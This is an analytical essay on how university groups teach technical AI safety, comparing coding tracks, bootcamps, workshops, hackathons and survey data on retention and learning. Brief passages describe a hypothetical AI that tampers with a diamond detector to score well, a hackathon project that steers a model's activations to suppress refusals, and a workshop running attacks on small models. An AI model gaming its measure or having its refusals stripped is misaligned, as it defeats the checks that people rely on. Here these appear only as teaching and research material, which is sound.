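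Georgia Tech organised its groups more loosely. The groups started in late March 2025, partly because ARENA itself had limited places and seemed aimed at working professionals. Eight people had joined by the time the organisers wrote *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, and most of them planned to become full-time AI safety researchers. Attendance at the virtual meetings was a constant problem, so the organisers planned in-person groups for the autumn, with food and bubble tea.

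A year later, Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative had closed its coding tracks. Participants had worked through ARENA-style material in accountability groups, and organisers had offered mentorship on request. Of about 40 participants, only two were still working with the group. The organisers concluded that "a demanding curriculum just cannot be hosted in a low contact way".

Someone who finished the exercises and left for a research job would count as lost in the two-in-40 figure, so it isn't a completion rate. More than 15 of the group's members went on to paid fellowships or full-time roles that year. The organisers don't report how many of the 40 finished a chapter or how long they kept attending. Still, they knew the participants and chose to stop the groups, which suggests that they also thought the groups were going badly.

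The organisers replaced the groups with self-contained workshops of two to three hours on single topics, and they are helping ARENA write shorter notebooks on subjects such as attacks on language models. They think this approach needs far fewer resources and achieves similar results for motivated people. They give no figures for this, and if hardly anyone stayed in the long course, its results would be easy to match.

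### The Finnish and Australian programmes

The Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp, held in the summer of 2025, was more intensive. Two Aalto University students, a computer science undergraduate and a mathematics PhD student who had attended ARENA, set it up in about a month. About 80 people applied. The organisers interviewed the 25 most promising, gave them a one-hour coding test, and offered places to 13, who all accepted. Participants studied ARENA remotely for five weeks, about half of them full-time, and then spent a week in Finland on research projects.

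The PhD student was online for three or four hours a day and met participants individually. Several were very stressed, and he sometimes cut their workload so that they wouldn't quit. Pair programming, which ARENA relies on, happened only a few times. Participants' time zones were up to 16 hours apart, and they moved through the material at different speeds and hardly knew one another. The organisers had been prepared to lose a third of the participants, but they describe a final cohort of 12, so it seems that at most one person dropped out.

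The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) ran from March to May 2025 for students and professionals in Sydney and Melbourne. Although it was not a student club, it also had to teach ARENA to people with other commitments. It admitted 21 of 46 applicants without interviews. Participants met on 14 Saturdays from 9:30 to 5, with the last three weeks set aside for projects. Each session began with a one-hour lecture, and participants worked in pairs that changed weekly. A paid teaching assistant helped remotely.

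Nineteen of the 21 participants finished, which meant attending at least 10 sessions and completing a project. Each had put down a bond of 150 Australian dollars, and those who finished got back 165. The programme cost about 900 Australian dollars per participant, even with free rooms and volunteers doing much of the organising, so a group copying it without volunteers would pay more.

Pairing worked less well than the organisers had hoped, because partners with very different skills sometimes slowed each other down. But the slower partner can also learn a lot. In *deco's quick takes*, deco recalls learning twice as much at an Oxford bootcamp from a more experienced partner's explanations as from struggling alone. At UBC, people mostly worked alone and still stayed, so pairing does not seem essential for keeping a group together.

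### How much of the course fits into a term

UBC's whole track was about as long as one week of ARENA. It had seven four-hour sessions, or 28 hours including dinner and breaks. In the discussion under *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a former participant puts ARENA's working day at 5.5 to 6.5 hours, or roughly 30 hours over five days.

The ARENA bootcamp teaches its fundamentals chapter in one week. UBC's students covered half of the chapter in about the same number of hours. The comparison is rough because ARENA selects strong programmers, and even they skip some exercises.

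ARENA has four taught weeks before its project week, or about 120 hours. A group working at the bootcamp's pace would need 30 four-hour evenings, which is more than four terms of seven meetings. At UBC's pace of 56 hours per chapter, the four chapters would take 224 hours, or 56 evenings over eight terms, and most undergraduates would have graduated by then. Chapter 4, which is not one of these four, would add more time. The estimate of 120 hours may be low, since ARENA aimed to give participants in its second run at least 240 hours.

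People working without staff would probably need longer still. ARENA's report on its June 2026 run says the 26 people who completed it guessed that learning the same content alone would have taken them about 9.6 weeks. If they were thinking of 30-hour weeks, that is 288 hours. ARENA reported that the previous cohort guessed 9.4 weeks, and 3.2 weeks for the interpretability week alone. Both groups had just enjoyed the staffed version and may overrate how much it helped.

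Longer sessions help. Justice believed that other university groups met for eight hours a week and got halfway through Chapter 1 on average. If their programmes lasted about as long as UBC's, they got three times as far in twice the time. Part of the reason may be that students lose less time getting started when they work for a whole day. But the average is second-hand, and those groups may have had stronger students. Eight hours a week for a 12-week term is still only 96 hours.

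TARA covered about one ARENA day each Saturday, and participants studied for almost three and a half hours more during the week. At that rate, ARENA's full five-week programme would have taken 25 weeks. The organisers dropped reinforcement learning and kept the fundamentals, interpretability and evaluations.

A term-length track therefore has to leave out most of the course, and the choice of what to cut matters more than the pace. *How to work through the ARENA program on your own* recommends the prerequisites, the day on image-recognition networks, the day on building a transformer and the introduction to interpretability. It treats ray tracing as unnecessary and says people can skip backpropagation. The recommended parts would take about five days, or 30 hours, at the bootcamp's pace. UBC's students ended their term halfway through the fundamentals. If they had covered only the recommended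 parts, they could have reached induction heads in one term at the bootcamp's pace, or in two at their own.

Some people go faster by skipping more exercises. *ARENA learning experience*, a self-study log, records three hours on the transformer set and five on the introduction to interpretability. Its author skipped some exercises and found parts of the interpretability set hard to understand.

ARENA used to advise people to write the exercises without a coding assistant. In *New ARENA material*, McDougall leans towards letting more people use language models to move quickly and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile. With these models, a group starting today could get through much more in 28 hours than UBC did, but the number of notebooks finished would be a weaker measure of understanding. A facilitator could check understanding by asking people to predict what will happen when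 one line of code changes.

### Why some groups kept their members

The programmes differ in almost everything that might affect retention. The London bootcamp is included for comparison.

| Programme | Places and applicants | Setting | Help | Who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBC | 15 of 26 | Four-hour evenings in person | PhD student in the room | Little dropout, no figure |
| Georgia Tech | Not reported | Remote at first, in person planned | Mentors on request | 2 of about 40 still working with the group |
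| Finland | 13 of about 80 | Five weeks remote, one in person | PhD student online 3–4 hours a day | Apparently 12 of 13 |
| TARA | 21 of 46 | Full Saturdays in person | Paid assistant, remote | 19 of 21 |
| ARENA, summer 2026 | 27 of 571 | Full-time in person | Several assistants | 26 of 27 |

Justice ranked food as the top explanation, which makes sense for a session that runs through dinner. But the Finnish participants studied at home for five weeks, and nearly all of them stayed. Georgia Tech planned to provide food from the autumn of 2025 and still closed its groups, so the food, if it was provided, wasn't enough to keep them open.

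The Finnish bootcamp also suggests that remote attendance alone doesn't explain Georgia Tech's result. But its participants had passed an interview and a coding test and had a trip to Finland ahead of them, so they had much more reason to turn up than an ordinary student who joins a video call after a day of lectures.

People kept attending four-hour evenings, full Saturdays and full-time weeks, so session length doesn't distinguish the tracks that kept their members from those that lost them. Length seems to affect how far a group gets more than whether its members come back.

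Strict admission probably helps retention, but UBC accepted more than half of its applicants and TARA nearly half. Georgia Tech does not report how it chose participants. If anyone could join, many of the 40 may have lacked the commitment to finish any programme.

Academic credit can't explain the differences, because none of the reports mentions any. TARA's bond is the closest thing to an external incentive. It probably discouraged some people from quitting and others from applying, and both effects would raise the completion rate.

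The remaining explanation is regular contact, which Georgia Tech's organisers chose. It fits every row of the table. In the four programmes that kept people, someone who knew the material was available at fixed times, whereas participants at Georgia Tech had to ask for help. Other evidence is consistent with this. TARA's graduates put their chances of finishing the ARENA curriculum alone at 42% on average. One participant in the summer 2026 bootcamp said its main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, more than helping them work faster. An ARENA staff member, commenting on *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, said that people generally struggle to get through the material by themselves.

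It is still unclear whether people came back because someone was expecting them or because an expert helped them whenever they were stuck. An organised student with a register could do the job if being expected was enough, but a group without an expert would fail if people relied on that help. Justice thought that being an active researcher was useful but unnecessary, and that anyone who had completed the notebooks and knew PyTorch well could facilitate. That is encouraging for groups without academic staff, but Justice was a facilitator with a research background.

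Five programmes are far too few to settle this. Even if food, session length, expert help, admission, incentives and remote attendance were each a yes-or-no choice, there would be 64 combinations, and the programmes cover at most five. The numbers within each programme are also small. For 19 completions out of 21, the 95% confidence interval for the true completion rate is about 70% to 99%. UBC has no comparable figure, and Georgia Tech counted something else.

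A large group could test in one term whether participants benefit from a helper's expertise or just from regular contact with a helper. It could accept 40 people and assign them at random to two rooms with the same exercises, hours and food. A PhD student would help in one room. In the other, an undergraduate would take attendance and encourage people, but refer anyone with a technical question to the hints and a language model. The organisers would record who comes each week and the last exercise that each person can explain. If people kept coming to both rooms but only those in the PhD student's room could explain their code, then regular contact would be enough for retention and expertise would matter for learning.

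## Organisers' reports on weekend workshops and short bootcamps

Weekend workshops mostly avoid the attendance problems of a term-long coding track, because people who have travelled to a retreat usually stay until Sunday and don't have to decide each week whether to come back. But a weekend has only perhaps 15 to 20 hours of working time, so the choice of activity matters a lot. At some events participants work on an open research problem, while at others they mainly meet researchers, follow a guided exercise, or compete in a hackathon, where teams build something before a deadline.

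### Working on an open problem

The AI safety group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) ran a weekend called "Define, Design, and Align" for people who wanted to test their aptitude for theoretical alignment research, which is mostly reasoning about how to keep future AI systems safe, with few or no experiments. Ament, who organised the content, gives no date for the weekend, but it was probably in late 2022 or 2023. The questions came from an application form for MATS, then called SERI MATS, and applications for that round closed on 24 October 2022 (SERI MATS, 2022). Ament also compares the turnout with the number of people who had tried the questions "in the past year".

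Fifteen people from five universities attended. Ten were undergraduates, and the others were PhD candidates or early in their careers. All of them already had some experience of research, AI safety and machine learning. The organisers gave an opening presentation, paired people with similar interests, and left most of the weekend free. Participants could discuss their ideas with Thomas Kwa, a research contractor at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for theoretical work. The pairs presented their progress on Sunday.

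For one question on the application form, applicants had to imagine an infinitely fast computer with unlimited memory and design a way to produce an AI that maximises the amount of diamond in the universe. They also had to list every difficulty they noticed and explain how the design would fail if it didn't work.

A pair might start by having the computer simulate every possible plan and pick the one that yields the most diamond, but they then need a way to count diamond inside the simulation. If the computer counts whatever sets off a diamond detector, the plan it picks may be to tamper with the detector. If it counts carbon atoms in a certain arrangement, the pair has to find those atoms in a model of physics that the computer worked out for itself, which may contain nothing recognisable as an atom. A few hours of this is good practice at finding flaws in one's own proposal.

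But a pair can easily believe they have closed a hole when they haven't, and they have no test that would reveal the mistake. They need a critic, and UCLA had one outside researcher for about seven pairs. Spending an hour with each pair would have taken most of a working day. Some participants said they would have liked scheduled discussion time with Kwa, or optional group activities to break up the unstructured work. Ament planned to add team building and expert lectures to later workshops.

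Many participants also found the questions too narrow to let them pursue what interested them. Ament suggests letting people change topic partway through if their partner and the organisers agree. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* recommends replacing ARENA's exercises with four week-long research sprints. One commenter thought students would feel lost in these unless organisers gave them very specific projects of 20 to 30 hours with concrete goals. Both concerns could be right, because UCLA's participants had done research before, and students with less experience probably need narrower questions.

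Ament reports an "8.75 average net promoter score", which looks like a mean rating out of 10. A true net promoter score is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less, so it can range from −100 to 100. It can't be calculated from the mean alone. If 12 people answered, ten 9s, an 8 and a 7 would average 8.75 and give a net promoter score of 83, while four 10s, a 9 and seven 8s would have the same average but give a score of 42. At least three of the 15 participants seem to have skipped the question, because no set of 13, 14 or 15 whole-number ratings averages 8.75.

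The rating measures only whether people enjoyed the weekend and would recommend it. An expert's opinion of the proposals would be better evidence. Ament encouraged the pairs to write up their ideas so that Kwa or another researcher could assess them, but that feedback was still pending when Ament wrote the post. The post has no later update about the feedback and no comments, so the only recorded assessment is the organiser's own judgement that the research was good for the time available.

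Ament also estimates that the workshop very roughly doubled the number of people who had seriously tried these questions in a year, because the mentor who set them had received only about 15 answers. The estimate reflects how few people had tried the questions more than it reflects progress on them. Working in pairs, 15 people would have produced seven or eight answers.

In the discussion under the 2022 account by Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment, an organiser advising the founder of the University of Southern California's club was wary of student research without experienced mentors. They doubted that students would get much out of projects they had devised themselves, and warned that a badly mentored project could put people off AI safety altogether. They thought teaching machine learning was almost as valuable and much easier to do well. UCLA's weekend carried less of this risk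 because a researcher had written the questions and pairs who made no progress had spent only two days on them.

A weekend like UCLA's can give students practice in proposing research and judging arguments, the two skills that reading groups and coding tracks seem to train least. Students don't practise reproducing results, because the weekend includes no experiments to reproduce.

### Meeting researchers

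The Harvard and MIT groups ran two retreats in 2022, attended by 85 different people. That number includes facilitators, mentors and guests as well as students who had recently finished the introductory course. The guests came from Redwood Research, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy, among other organisations. The organisers thought the retreats were unusually effective, even by the standards of retreats. At each one, several participants said they had become significantly more likely to pursue a career in alignment research or a related field, such as policy.

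The organisers don't report how many people said this or how many followed through. People said it to their hosts just after a weekend they had enjoyed, when favourable answers are especially likely. A student can also decide on a research career without having become better at research.

*Are we cooked?* (2026), a Carnegie Mellon student's account of a later workshop held by the same two groups, gives a clearer idea of what participants take away. The student dates the first day to Friday 28 March 2026, but that was a Saturday. The dates are probably one day off, which would mean the workshop ran from 27 to 29 March 2026. The year could be wrong instead, since 28 March was a Friday in 2025, but the title also includes the year 2026, and the groups held their spring 2025 workshop in April. That earlier workshop also had at least two professors among its speakers, while the student counts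 only one talk from academia.

On Friday evening, a speaker from Anthropic asked the audience to estimate the probability that AI would kill more than a billion people under scenarios such as different types of regulation. Saturday was full of talks, small-group discussions and one-to-one conversations. The speakers included David Bau, a professor who runs an interpretability laboratory, and staff from Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The student talked and thought about AI safety from 10 a.m. until 5 a.m. the next day.

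On the flight to Boston, the student had written down their views. They believed companies exaggerated the AI race between the United States and China, mainly to escape regulation. They also thought the world would not end within five years, and that students should stay at university and build solid foundations. They thought it might be easier to regulate AI or shut it down than to align it, and they were generally hostile to AI companies.

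On the way home they wrote that there were real reasons to think AI might soon automate all research. They had started to accept that working at OpenAI was not inherently wrong for someone with good intentions. They still favoured full regulation, and had met more people who agreed than they expected. They still wanted to go to graduate school, but after Bau advised doing a PhD only once, and with something you badly need to teach others, they considered working in industry or at a nonprofit first.

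These are large changes for one weekend, but they concern forecasts and careers. The account doesn't mention anyone reproducing a result or working through a paper's evidence. The student came closest to practising judgement when someone pointed out that the student kept using phrases such as "true knowledge" to argue that AI could not replace researchers. The student conceded that this might be a way of coping. It is useful to have a stranger find the weak point in an argument, and members of a student group who have all read the same texts may be bad at finding it.

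It is also hard to tell how much of the change came from better arguments and how much from lack of sleep and the company. The student describes feeling "alone" for the next couple of days and learned that other people feel the same after these workshops. Organisers could ask all participants to write down their views beforehand, as the student did, and again a month later to see which changes had lasted.

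Students at universities where no professor works on AI safety may go mainly for access to someone like Bau. In this account, though, the advice was about when to start a PhD. A student who brought a one-page proposal could have asked what was wrong with it and got ten minutes of faculty guidance.

Other joint weekends have included more hands-on work, such as building a transformer, and might do more for research skills.

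### Following a guided exercise

In 2025–26, Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative ran a two-hour, ARENA-style technical workshop on AI security for 22 people from its introductory courses. The initiative has since replaced its long coding groups with workshops like this. Two hours, about a third of an ARENA day, is enough time to try one idea, such as running a known attack on a small model, adding a defence and measuring the difference. The organisers don't report what the participants could do afterwards.

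ARBOx, the two-week bootcamp run by the Oxford group OAISI, lasts roughly 30 times as long. It is a shortened ARENA course that OAISI modelled on CaMLAB, a similar bootcamp in Cambridge. The first ARBOx ran from 6 to 17 January 2025, according to OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx* (2024), and the group had run three before announcing a fourth for summer 2026.

A teaching assistant at the second bootcamp in the summer of 2025, who also wrote *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, recalled that a typical day started with a lecture. Researchers gave short talks over lunch, and participants spent the afternoon programming in pairs, with teaching assistants available to help.

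| Day | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | Image-recognition networks |
| 2 | Building a transformer |
| 3 | Induction heads |
| 4 | Redwood's study of "Mary" and "John" |
| 5 | Another interpretability set, probably on sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's activations into simpler features |
| 6–7 | Reinforcement learning |
| 8–10 | Project |

ARBOx participants reached induction heads on the third day, while UBC's evening track had not reached transformers after seven weeks. ARBOx moves faster partly because it has full days and teaching assistants, but also because it skips most of ARENA's fundamentals chapter. The assistant recommends ARBOx over the full ARENA course because it offers much of the value in 40% of the time.

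The guided part takes seven days. If the working days are as long as ARENA's, that is about 38 to 46 hours, which leaves 16 to 20 hours for the project. On day 4 participants rebuild a published analysis, but they do so through ready-made exercises rather than by writing the code from the paper's description.

The project days come closer to that, because participants make more of the decisions. For the fourth bootcamp, OAISI (2026) suggested replicating recent alignment research such as the work on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow harmful task began to misbehave much more widely. Three days is enough to reproduce a main effect if the models are small and the code runs, but it leaves very little time to find out why an effect failed to appear, which is often the most instructive part of a replication.

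Students run ARBOx, but undergraduates are not its main audience. For the second bootcamp, OAISI (2025) wanted people who did not yet know mechanistic interpretability. It expected postgraduates and working professionals to fit best, though it also considered strong undergraduates. Applicants need not attend Oxford. The bootcamp is free and includes lunch and accommodation for people from elsewhere, and OAISI may help with travel. Far more applicants meet the technical requirements than OAISI can accept. In 2026 the group considered a parallel stream for people interested in work other than research, such as communication and grantmaking, but dropped it.

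Lester, OAISI's president, who worked on admissions and evaluation for the second and third bootcamps, has reported some survey results. On average, participants rated their agreement that ARBOx helped them develop technical skills in machine learning for AI safety at 9.15 out of 10. They agreed much less that it had helped them by impressing other programmes. Of the 19 people who answered the survey after the second bootcamp, 14 were happy with its length and the other 5 wanted it to be longer.

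The length result is useful to anyone planning a bootcamp, because people who felt lost or bored for two weeks would probably not have asked for more. The 9.15 rating is harder to interpret. Participants who arrived knowing nothing about transformers and built one on the second day had certainly learned something, but they could not compare their new skills with what research requires. Lester thinks much of the benefit is confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, and acknowledges that ratings at the end of a programme can mislead.

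For that reason, OAISI had begun a six-month follow-up survey. It does not appear to have published the results. Its announcement of the fourth bootcamp instead lists where alumni have gone, such as MATS and Anthropic. Critics attribute these placements partly to selection.

OAISI is well placed to learn more because it turns away applicants who meet its requirements. It could choose most participants as usual and draw lots for the last few places among applicants it rates equally. Six months later, it could give the winners and losers of the draw the same short paper and ask them to reproduce one figure and name the weakest claim. With five places in each draw, collecting enough people would take several bootcamps, but OAISI has been running about two a year.

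### Competing in a hackathon

Georgia Tech's group organised a track on evaluations at AI ATL, the university's largest AI hackathon. Yixiong, co-director of the group, reports that about 350 people took part in the hackathon and submitted 104 projects. Sixteen teams, with about 50 members, entered the safety track, but only six of their projects were solid and relevant. Teams could enter as many tracks as they liked, so some of the other ten had probably built something unrelated and entered it in every track.

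The organisers provided mentors, example projects and about half an hour of background reading. Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, taught a workshop on building and evaluating agents. Staff from METR and the Center for AI Safety gave talks. About 30 people attended each session, and some complained that the sessions took time away from their projects. Yixiong recommends holding them before participants start building, and thinks a stronger presence at the venue could have doubled the number of solid projects.

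In one of the six, DiALignment, the team steered a model's activations away from refusal and measured how often it still refused requests. This is a sensible weekend project. To interpret the result, a reviewer would want two checks. The first is to steer by the same amount in an unrelated direction, because any large push might disrupt refusals. The second is to test whether the steered model still answers harmless questions properly, since a model that produces nonsense does not refuse either. Both checks are quick once the code works, but a team with an hour left will usually choose to improve its demonstration instead.

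Hackathons train people to get code running and to turn a vague idea into something they can measure. They do less to improve judgement unless someone examines the teams' evidence closely, and requiring teams to write up that evidence helps. At one Apart hackathon, teams had 48 hours to produce a report of four to eight pages, which a reviewer can check for missing controls.

Georgia Tech's track worked better as recruitment. According to *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, about half of those who submitted to it later joined the introductory fellowship or became engaged members. That would be about 25 of the 50, slightly more than the 20 who, by Yixiong's estimate, had engaged with AI safety to a medium or high degree during the hackathon. Either some people joined after engaging very little with the subject, or the organisers were counting only the teams that took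 the track seriously. Many of the entrants may also have already been curious about AI safety.

The hackathon led people into the introductory course, whereas an advanced programme is meant to come after that course. Yixiong notes that most of the solid projects came from people new to AI safety. For more advanced work, the organisers favour hackathons for a specialised audience, such as a group of machine-learning PhD students.

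UBC AI Safety had much less success with a one-day project sprint. Lucy and Josh report that only two people came, which they blame on the lack of mentorship and on holding it in the week before final exams. An earlier optional project, during the mid-term break, attracted a few expressions of interest but no projects. Lucy and Josh also regret asking busy students to find extra time partway through a course, instead of making the project compulsory and announcing it at the start. Both attempts were for people in the group's introductory programme, so the turnout does not show how graduates of a coding track would respond.

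### What happens on Monday

Organisers at Georgia Tech tried to use short sprints to lead people into longer research. They asked people to read the list of SPAR projects, choose a few mentors, propose extensions of those mentors' work, and spend one or two weeks on a research sprint. They also offered to help contact outside mentors. Nobody pursued a project independently afterwards.

Georgia Tech's participants would have had to find a mentor first, and UBC's had no mentors, which may explain part of the result. In both cases the project was also optional, and students had to find extra time for it. Programmes that schedule project time avoid this second problem. ARBOx schedules projects in its last three days, and the Finnish bootcamp described in *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* reserved its whole final week for an on-site research sprint. UBC's new organisers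 plan to add a project to every technical and governance programme, with ideas they have already narrowed down and clear criteria for success.

A project done during the event still needs a reader afterwards. When a pair presents on Sunday afternoon, the audience is hearing the idea for the first time and has a few minutes to respond. The serious objections tend to come later, once someone has read a written version and looked for flaws. Without such a reader, the students may never learn whether their proposal was sound, and will repeat any mistakes in the next one.

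This need not take much time. Before the workshop ends, the organisers could schedule a second meeting for two weeks later and ask each pair to send two pages in advance. At half an hour per write-up, a researcher could read and criticise the work of seven pairs in three and a half hours. If the pairs then revised their proposals and the researcher scored both versions without knowing which was which, the group would also find out whether the criticism had helped.

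## Surveys of organisers and participants

Student groups rarely test what their members can do, so most of the numbers on learning in these programmes come from questionnaires. Organisers have voted on which formats work, and participants have rated their own skills.

### What organisers voted for

Organisers from 13 university groups pooled their opinions on running a club by voting at OASIS 3.0, an August workshop for AI safety group organisers. The workshop most likely took place in 2024, because OASIS 4.0 followed in January and *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, which came out of OASIS 4.0, contains forecasts that start with 2025. That would make the votes more than two years old. They came before UBC's coding track and before Georgia Tech closed its own.

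In June of that year, 13 current and prospective organisers from nine universities met online. They considered writing a guide together, but worried that people would adopt one another's opinions. Instead they asked 11 universities for separate accounts of about two pages each, and received seven. In August, about 15 organisers at the workshop voted on 21 claims based on those accounts, then discussed eight of them, mostly the controversial ones. Thirteen groups took part in at least one stage, but not all of them voted.

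| Claim | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootcamps such as ARENA require too much commitment from students, so university groups should not run them | 3.5 | 5 |
| Bootcamps should have a few long, intense sessions instead of shorter weekly meetings | 6 | 2 |
| Research projects are generally a good activity after the introductory course | 7 | 5 |
| Participants should do the readings during the session | 9 | 2 |

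The half vote presumably came from someone who was torn. Only eight or nine of the roughly 15 organisers took a side on each bootcamp question, perhaps because the others had never run a bootcamp.

An organiser could think that a bootcamp demands too much commitment from most students and still want to run one for the few who can manage it. Contrary to the vote, the published summary has a heading, marked as uncertain, saying that such programmes are not well suited to university groups. The summary also draws on the earlier accounts, which may explain the difference. It reports more agreement on the conditions for success: long sessions, and an organiser who can help participants debug their code.

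The vote on projects was close, and the claim did not mention mentors. The summary described projects as valuable when good mentors are available, again with the label "uncertain". Groups that had tried their own research had at most mixed success. Some organisers argued that a club without highly skilled graduate students should not try to teach basic research skills, because universities often offer undergraduates a better first project. Organisers also agreed by 8 to 3 that most groups were not doing enough to reach faculty.

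A clear majority favoured reading in the session, although perhaps most groups at the time did not do it, so some of the nine may have voted for something they had not tried. The question also concerned introductory courses. An organiser at the University of Buenos Aires later commented that most participants there read the material beforehand, but almost nobody did the exercises. If that is common, homework is a bigger problem for coding tracks than for reading groups.

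It is easy to read too much into votes this small. If eight people each tossed a coin, they would split 6 to 2 or more unevenly 29% of the time, and 12 people would split 7 to 5 or more unevenly 77% of the time. Only the vote on reading had a split that would be fairly unusual by chance, with a probability of 6.5%.

That calculation also assumes that the organisers made up their minds independently, but they did not. They go to the same workshops, read each other's advice and mostly depend on the same funder. For example, Lucy and Josh thank Neav Topaz and Chris Tardy for comments on their account of UBC's group, and the same two people commented on drafts of *The Short Timelines Strategy*. A new organiser can hear about one group's bad experience with a bootcamp from four people and mistake it for four separate experiences. The votes are still useful for showing where experienced organisers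 disagreed. For instance, a new organiser who hears that bootcamps don't work at universities can learn from them that a small majority of voters rejected that view.

Advice from the same circle became more favourable to bootcamps a few months later. *The Short Timelines Strategy* recommends selective programmes for highly skilled participants, using material from ARENA and giving priority to graduate students. This advice rests on a forecast that AI will soon do most safety research, in which case groups should concentrate on people who can contribute within two or three years. A commenter objected that people with little experience in AI safety have often done some of the best work. Neither the strategy nor the comment includes data on how well either kind of student learns.

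### UBC's survey of its own participants

In the autumn of 2024, Lucy and Josh tried to measure whether participants' career intentions changed during UBC's technical introductory course. After the first session and again after the seventh, participants anonymously rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The 22 answers from the first survey and the 16 from the second differed little. The founders had expected the arguments about AI risk to change more people's plans.

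Losing six of the 22 respondents is a serious problem because it could change the average even if nobody changed their mind. For example, if 16 people had first answered 4 and the other six had answered 2, the average would have risen from 3.5 to 4.0 when those six left. The answers were anonymous, so the organisers could not compare each person's first answer with their second. A private code word on both forms would have let them do this without revealing any names.

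The question was also about careers, not technical skills. OAISI did ask ARBOx participants about their technical skills, but the published ratings were collected only after the bootcamp.

### ARENA's ratings before and after

ARENA has the best-documented surveys of learning in this area, but its participants receive far more help than most student groups can offer. For the January and February 2026 round, ARENA used a coding test and interviews to choose most of its 29 participants from about 370 applicants. Seven participants had a doctorate or were working towards one, and only one was an undergraduate.

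All 29 participants rated their skills before the first day and again on the last, on a scale from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). ARENA had asked similar questions in autumn 2025 and repeated them in the May and June 2026 round.

| Round | People | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2025 | 27 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.2 to 7.0 |
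| January–February 2026 | 29 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 |
| May–June 2026 | 26 | 3.7 to 6.4 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.7 to 7.3 |

Ratings rose by about 2.5 to 3.5 points in every subject and every round. Unlike at UBC, dropout can't explain the rise, because hardly anyone left. People who spend five weeks writing code with expert help almost certainly learn something, so the direction of the result is believable.

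The size of the gains is harder to interpret. By the end of the winter round, participants rated their confidence at identifying circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, at 8.7, but their confidence in interpretability as a whole at only 7.0. In the summer round, they rated themselves 7.9 at building an agent with DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, but 6.0 at reinforcement learning. Both groups were more confident about the exercises they had just completed than about the wider field, which suggests that they were not just giving high marks to everything.

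The results for evaluations are more worrying. In the summer round, participants' average confidence in designing evaluations rose from 5.0 to 8.1. Yet some also wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance, which are central to evaluation design. These may have been the participants who rated themselves low, but with an average of 8.1, many could have felt competent without knowing how to tell whether their evaluation was any good. Participants also said these exercises gave them less immediate feedback than earlier ones, so they had fewer chances to find out.

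Comparisons between rounds are even weaker. ARENA took the high starting ratings in January as a sign of a strong cohort. In May, the most academically senior group so far gave lower starting ratings for reinforcement learning and evaluations, and ARENA suggested that doctoral students from other fields were especially aware of the gaps in their knowledge. Both explanations are plausible, so an outsider can't infer much about a person's skill from a starting rating of 3 or 4. The figures also contain small inconsistencies. For example, ARENA gives the starting average for interpretability in the autumn 2025 round as 3.7 in one place and 3.4 in another.

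### How long it would take alone

ARENA also reported, by subject, how long participants estimated they would have needed to reach the same proficiency alone. The winter cohort's estimates totalled 9.4 weeks, about 2.4 times the four weeks of teaching.

| Round | Fundamentals | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2025 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 10.8 |
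| January–February 2026 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 9.4 |
| May–June 2026 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 9.6 |

Taken at face value, the estimate is fairly encouraging for unguided study, because participants thought they could learn the material by themselves, only more slowly. If they meant 30-hour weeks, a student with eight free hours a week would need about 35 weeks, or three 12-week terms. Participants expected guidance to save the most time on interpretability and reinforcement learning, and very little on evaluations. A group with a PhD student available for only a few evenings might spend those evenings on the first two subjects.

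The participants were guessing how long the material would take them alone, which they had not tried. Their enjoyment of the staffed version may have inflated the estimates, but people also often underestimate how long their own work will take. They also had to assume that they would finish. One participant in the summer round doubted that they "would have learned even 10% of any of this" alone, which is difficult to express as a number of weeks. TARA's graduates answered a more useful question when they estimated their chance of finishing the curriculum alone, which they put at 42%.

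The estimates for individual subjects were also unstable. Between winter and summer, the estimate for the fundamentals rose by a week, although ARENA lists the same topics for both rounds. This may be because ARENA's data for the fundamentals week included people who had skipped it, six in January but only two in May. The estimate for interpretability fell by 0.8 weeks, even though ARENA had added material. Several people in the summer round said that they or others had got through only about half of that week's material, so "the same proficiency" may have meant a lower level than in winter. These changes nearly cancel out, so the totals of 9.4 and 9.6 weeks differ less than the estimates for these two subjects.

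Participants compared working with ARENA's assistants, who are mostly not professors, to working alone, so their answers do not measure the effect of having faculty. A student group's coding track with regular meetings and a capable facilitator probably falls somewhere between the two.

Records from people who did study alone would be better evidence. ARENA's announcement of its autumn 2026 round mentions a Slack group for independent learners, and ARENA could ask the group's members to log their hours and the exercises they complete. Those who kept logging would be unusually persistent, but the logs of those who stopped would show where they gave up.

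### Misjudged starting skill

People who know little about a subject may not know enough to rate themselves accurately. Suppose a participant rates their interpretability skill at 5 on the first day and 7 on the last. By then they may realise that they had started at 2. The ratings show a gain of two points, but by the participant's new standard the gain was five. Some participants in the autumn of 2025 told ARENA that their ratings might have missed much of their progress because they had since discovered how much they hadn't known.

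From the winter round on, ARENA therefore also asked participants at the end how accurately they had assessed themselves five weeks earlier. It said this was an attempt to account for the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate it. In the winter round, roughly equal numbers thought they had overestimated themselves, underestimated themselves and been about right. In the summer round, most thought they had been broadly accurate, a significant minority thought they had rated themselves too low, and two thought too high.

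Whether the errors in the winter round cancelled out depends on how large they were. If ten people had started three points lower than they thought and ten had started one point higher, the true average gain for the 29 would be about 0.7 points larger than reported. ARENA could estimate the size of the errors by asking participants on the last day to rate their starting skill again, though those who want to see progress might remember themselves as worse than they were.

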